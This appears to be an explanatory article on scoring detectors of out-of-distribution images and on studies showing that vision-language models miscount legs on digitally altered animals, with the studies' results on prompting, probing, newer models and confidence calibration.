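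### How to score a detector of unfamiliar photos

A detector of unfamiliar photos gives each photo a familiarity score and rejects those that score below a threshold. The simplest detector uses the classifier's softmax confidence as the score. To compare detectors, researchers usually set each one's threshold so that it accepts 95% of the photos that fit one of the classifier's categories. They then count its false alarms, which are the photos that fit none of the categories but are accepted anyway. They fix the first rate, called recall, because a detector that rejected every photo would have no false alarms.

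As with the bird detector in the first section, precision also depends on how common the target is. If 100 of 10,000 photos show unlisted things, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 40% at this setting correctly rejects 60 of them and wrongly rejects 495 of the others.

The test is fair only if the "unlisted" photos contain nothing from the list. With ImageNet this is hard to ensure, because a photo of an unlisted plant may also show a bee, and "bee" is one of the 1,000 categories. A detector that accepts this photo is right, but the test counts this as a mistake. *In or Out?* (2023), by Bitterwolf and colleagues, found that such photos had made many detectors look worse than they were.

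The effect is largest for good detectors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 supposedly unlisted photos do contain a listed object. A detector that accepts 95 of these and 30% of the other 900 has a measured false-alarm rate of 36.5%, fairly close to the true 30%. A better detector that accepts the same 95 but only 5% of the 900 has a measured rate of 14%, almost three times the true rate. About two thirds of the acceptances counted as its mistakes are correct.

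Choosing photos by a classifier's mistakes probably increases contamination, just as it increases wrong labels. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes ImageNet-O, a companion to ImageNet-A, as images of unlisted things that models consistently give a listed name with high confidence. If a photo does contain a listed object, a good classifier will often name that object confidently, so selecting photos this way favours contaminated ones.

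Bitterwolf's team built a test set called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"). It has 5,879 photos in 64 categories, and the team inspected each one to make sure it showed nothing from ImageNet's list. Results for single categories can show what sort of thing a detector misses, but they are imprecise because each category has only about 92 photos on average. At that size, a false-alarm rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. ImageNet-OOD, also curated by hand, has 31,807 images in 637 categories.

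Clean photos improved many detectors' results, but *In or Out?* also concludes that most detection methods don't work reliably with every classifier. Many combinations of detector and classifier failed even the paper's "unit tests", simple inputs that any detector should reject. A detector's good result with one classifier is therefore weak evidence that it will work with another, so each pair needs to be tested together.

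### Animals with one leg too many

A chat model can answer that a photo shows none of the things it was asked about, but this helps only if the model bases its answer on what is in the picture. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, using pictures of animals altered to have an extra leg.

The team asked o4-mini, an OpenAI model, for a list of 100 well-known animals. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated a side view of each and then added one leg. The team checked the results by hand and kept 91 animals whose extra leg was clearly visible: 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They gave five models each picture at three image sizes and either asked, "How many legs does this animal have?" or told them to count the legs.

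The five models averaged 2.1% accuracy when counting the legs of the altered animals. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 got none right, and the best, GPT-4.1, got 9.5%. About 94% of the wrong answers gave the animal's usual number of legs. All five models scored 100% on 66 unaltered pictures, which also included logos, flags and game boards. People could count the legs almost perfectly after looking at a picture for two seconds, so the pictures were clear enough to count from.

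A perfect score on normal animals is no evidence that a model counted anything, because a program that recognised a dog and looked up the usual number would score the same.

### What prompting changed

Vo and colleagues first tried general instructions on their whole benchmark, which covers seven subjects, including altered logos and flags. Without these instructions, the five models averaged 17.1% accuracy. Telling them to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from the image raised the average to 18.9%, and asking them to double-check raised it to 19.8%.

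For the animals, the team also gave two models examples. Each prompt included pictures of a normal four-legged animal and a five-legged one, each with the correct leg count. In a stronger version, the team added that someone had verified the counts. In the last version, they also hinted that the animal in question had an unusual number of legs.

| Prompt | o4-mini: right | o4-mini: usual number | GPT-4.1: right | GPT-4.1: usual number |
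|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.2% | 97.3% | 9.5% | 79.7% |
| Two examples | 1.8% | 80.5% | 25.3% | 70.7% |
| Two "verified" examples | 2.6% | 77.9% | 23.8% | 72.5% |
| "Verified" examples and hint | 8.3% | 13.0% | 60.8% | 30.4% |

With the hint, o4-mini rarely gave the usual number, but more than 90% of its answers were still wrong, and most of the wrong answers were some other number. Expecting the usual number therefore can't be its only problem, since it also counted badly.

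GPT-4.1's score of 60.8% is much higher, but it is hard to interpret because the editing program only added legs and the prompt included a five-legged example. A program that always answered "five" would be right for all the mammals, which make up 75% of the pictures. A fairer test would keep the same prompt but also include animals with a missing leg and some normal animals.

To find out where the count goes wrong, the team trained a simple classifier on the output of the image network in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. The classifier could tell four-legged from five-legged mammals 95.3% of the time. The complete model was right 49.7% of the time, no better than chance, because it answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal. The team concludes that the image network detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it.

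This explanation is plausible, but the 95.3% may overstate how well the simple classifier detected legs. It trained on thousands of pictures from the same editing program, so it may also have learned to detect traces of the editing. Some of the complete model's trouble with legs is probably due to weak counting, since it was right only 65.5% of the time when it had to tell four plain rectangles from five, where there was no usual number to influence its answer.

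### Repeats with newer models

The first of the newer models did little better on the altered animals. Vo and colleagues report scores of 4.8% for GPT-5 and 2.6% for Grok 4, both released in 2025.

In May, *CounterCount* (2026) reported results for 16 models on its own synthetic pictures. The models averaged 91.6% on normal subjects and 49.5% on altered ones, and most of their wrong answers gave the subject's usual count. The difference between 49.5% and the other study's 2% doesn't measure progress, because the two studies used different pictures. In this study, warning the models that the number might be unusual, or letting them reason first, did make them rely more on the picture.

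Altered pictures also reduce accuracy on tasks other than counting. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), the open model Qwen3-VL 32B was 47.4 percentage points less accurate on altered pictures than on real ones for questions about direction, and 42.0 points less accurate for questions about spatial relations. Both figures are rough because each task had only 80 altered pictures.

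The most recent results are much better. In *BaseRSI*, a November preprint, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) used 128 questions on various subjects from Vo's benchmark. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 62.8%, GPT-6 Luna 50.8%, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B 74.7%. The mix of subjects may differ from the mix behind the 17.1% result from 2025, but that probably doesn't explain the whole rise, since the five older models averaged no more than 51% on any subject.

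The newer models still fail on some altered animals. In the preprint's tests, Qwen3.8 counted two legs on a three-legged bird in nine of ten runs, and four legs on a five-legged wolf in all ten. In 21 runs on each picture, four commercial models all answered "two" for the bird, and only GPT-6.1 Terra answered "five" for the wolf. The team picked these pictures because Qwen3.8 had trouble with them, so the results can't be used to estimate how often such mistakes happen.

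The altered pictures are more useful for separating two causes of error, too little visual detail and reliance on what is usual. Qwen3.8 divides an image into patches, and only 16 of them covered the bird's legs. When the team changed the model so that 280 patches did, it counted three legs in all five runs. The same change corrected its answer for the wolf, so the model had apparently lacked detail in both animal pictures. The change didn't help with a car whose logo had five rings instead of Audi's usual four. Although the model had the detail it needed, it still answered "four" in every run until the team also built in a counting procedure, after which it was right in six of seven.

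Better prompting now helps more than it did in 2025. Giving Qwen3.8 a more detailed view of the picture and a written counting procedure raised its score on the 128 questions from 74.7% to 87.0%, although giving it four worked examples lowered the score to 68.0%. Zhang and colleagues developed the procedure on other questions from the same benchmark, where most pictures are altered, so it may help less with an ordinary photo album.

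Training can also help, but the improvement may be narrow. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two small Qwen models on simple drawings of birds and normally four-legged animals, with the number of legs varied. The models' accuracy on Vo's altered animals rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%, but their gains on the other subjects were smaller and less consistent.

### When the usual number is the better answer

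For ordinary photos, assuming that an animal has the usual number of legs is often sensible, for the same reason that it is sensible to assume a plover on an American beach is the common species. Suppose one mammal photo in 100,000 really shows five legs, and a model can tell four legs from five 95% of the time. In 100,000 photos, the model will count five legs on about 5,000 normal animals, while only one animal really has five.

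Assuming the usual number of legs also helps when the camera can't see them all. A healthy dog photographed from the side often has one leg hidden behind another, and a model that reported only visible legs would describe it as three-legged. The question "How many legs does this animal have?" is about the animal, so "four" is correct. But the same assumption would lead the model to give the wrong number for a dog that has lost a leg, which is far more common than a dog with five.

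This defence doesn't cover the test pictures, in which people could see the extra leg at a glance. A model that can examine a clear picture more closely should get well beyond 95%, and then the evidence in the picture should outweigh the usual number of legs. Someone who asks how many legs a dog has may also have noticed something odd, which makes an unusual answer much more likely than for a random photo.

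### A forced answer and an expected one

An ordinary ImageNet classifier is correct if it labels a five-legged wolf "wolf", because its labels don't cover the number of legs. It gives a wrong label when the animal isn't on its list, because softmax assigns probabilities only to the listed labels. A chat model isn't limited to a list, so its answer could be that the animal is unfamiliar or that someone seems to have edited the picture. It is most likely to fail when the picture looks familiar enough to make the usual answer plausible.

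The leg tests limited this freedom by requiring a number in curly brackets. In one run with the finer view, Qwen3.8's reasoning mentioned that the wolf picture might be manipulated, but its final answer had to be a number, and it gave "five". The tests therefore don't measure how often a model would have raised the problem in a free reply.

In both cases, a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the whole benchmark five times, then asked the models how confident they were. The models were right 17.9% of the time, but their stated confidence averaged 91.3%. Asking again rarely exposed a mistake, because the models gave their most common answer to a question about 93% of the time.

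Making the model locate the legs before it counts them works better. Moondream-2B, a very small model with a counting function that returns the position of each object, scored 74.4% on the altered animals in 2025. The much larger Molmo-72B scored 48.9% overall and 90.1% on the questions where it marked positions first. The model, not the researchers, determined which questions those were, so they may have involved easier pictures. A list of positions also lets a person check the answer, because each position should fall on a leg.
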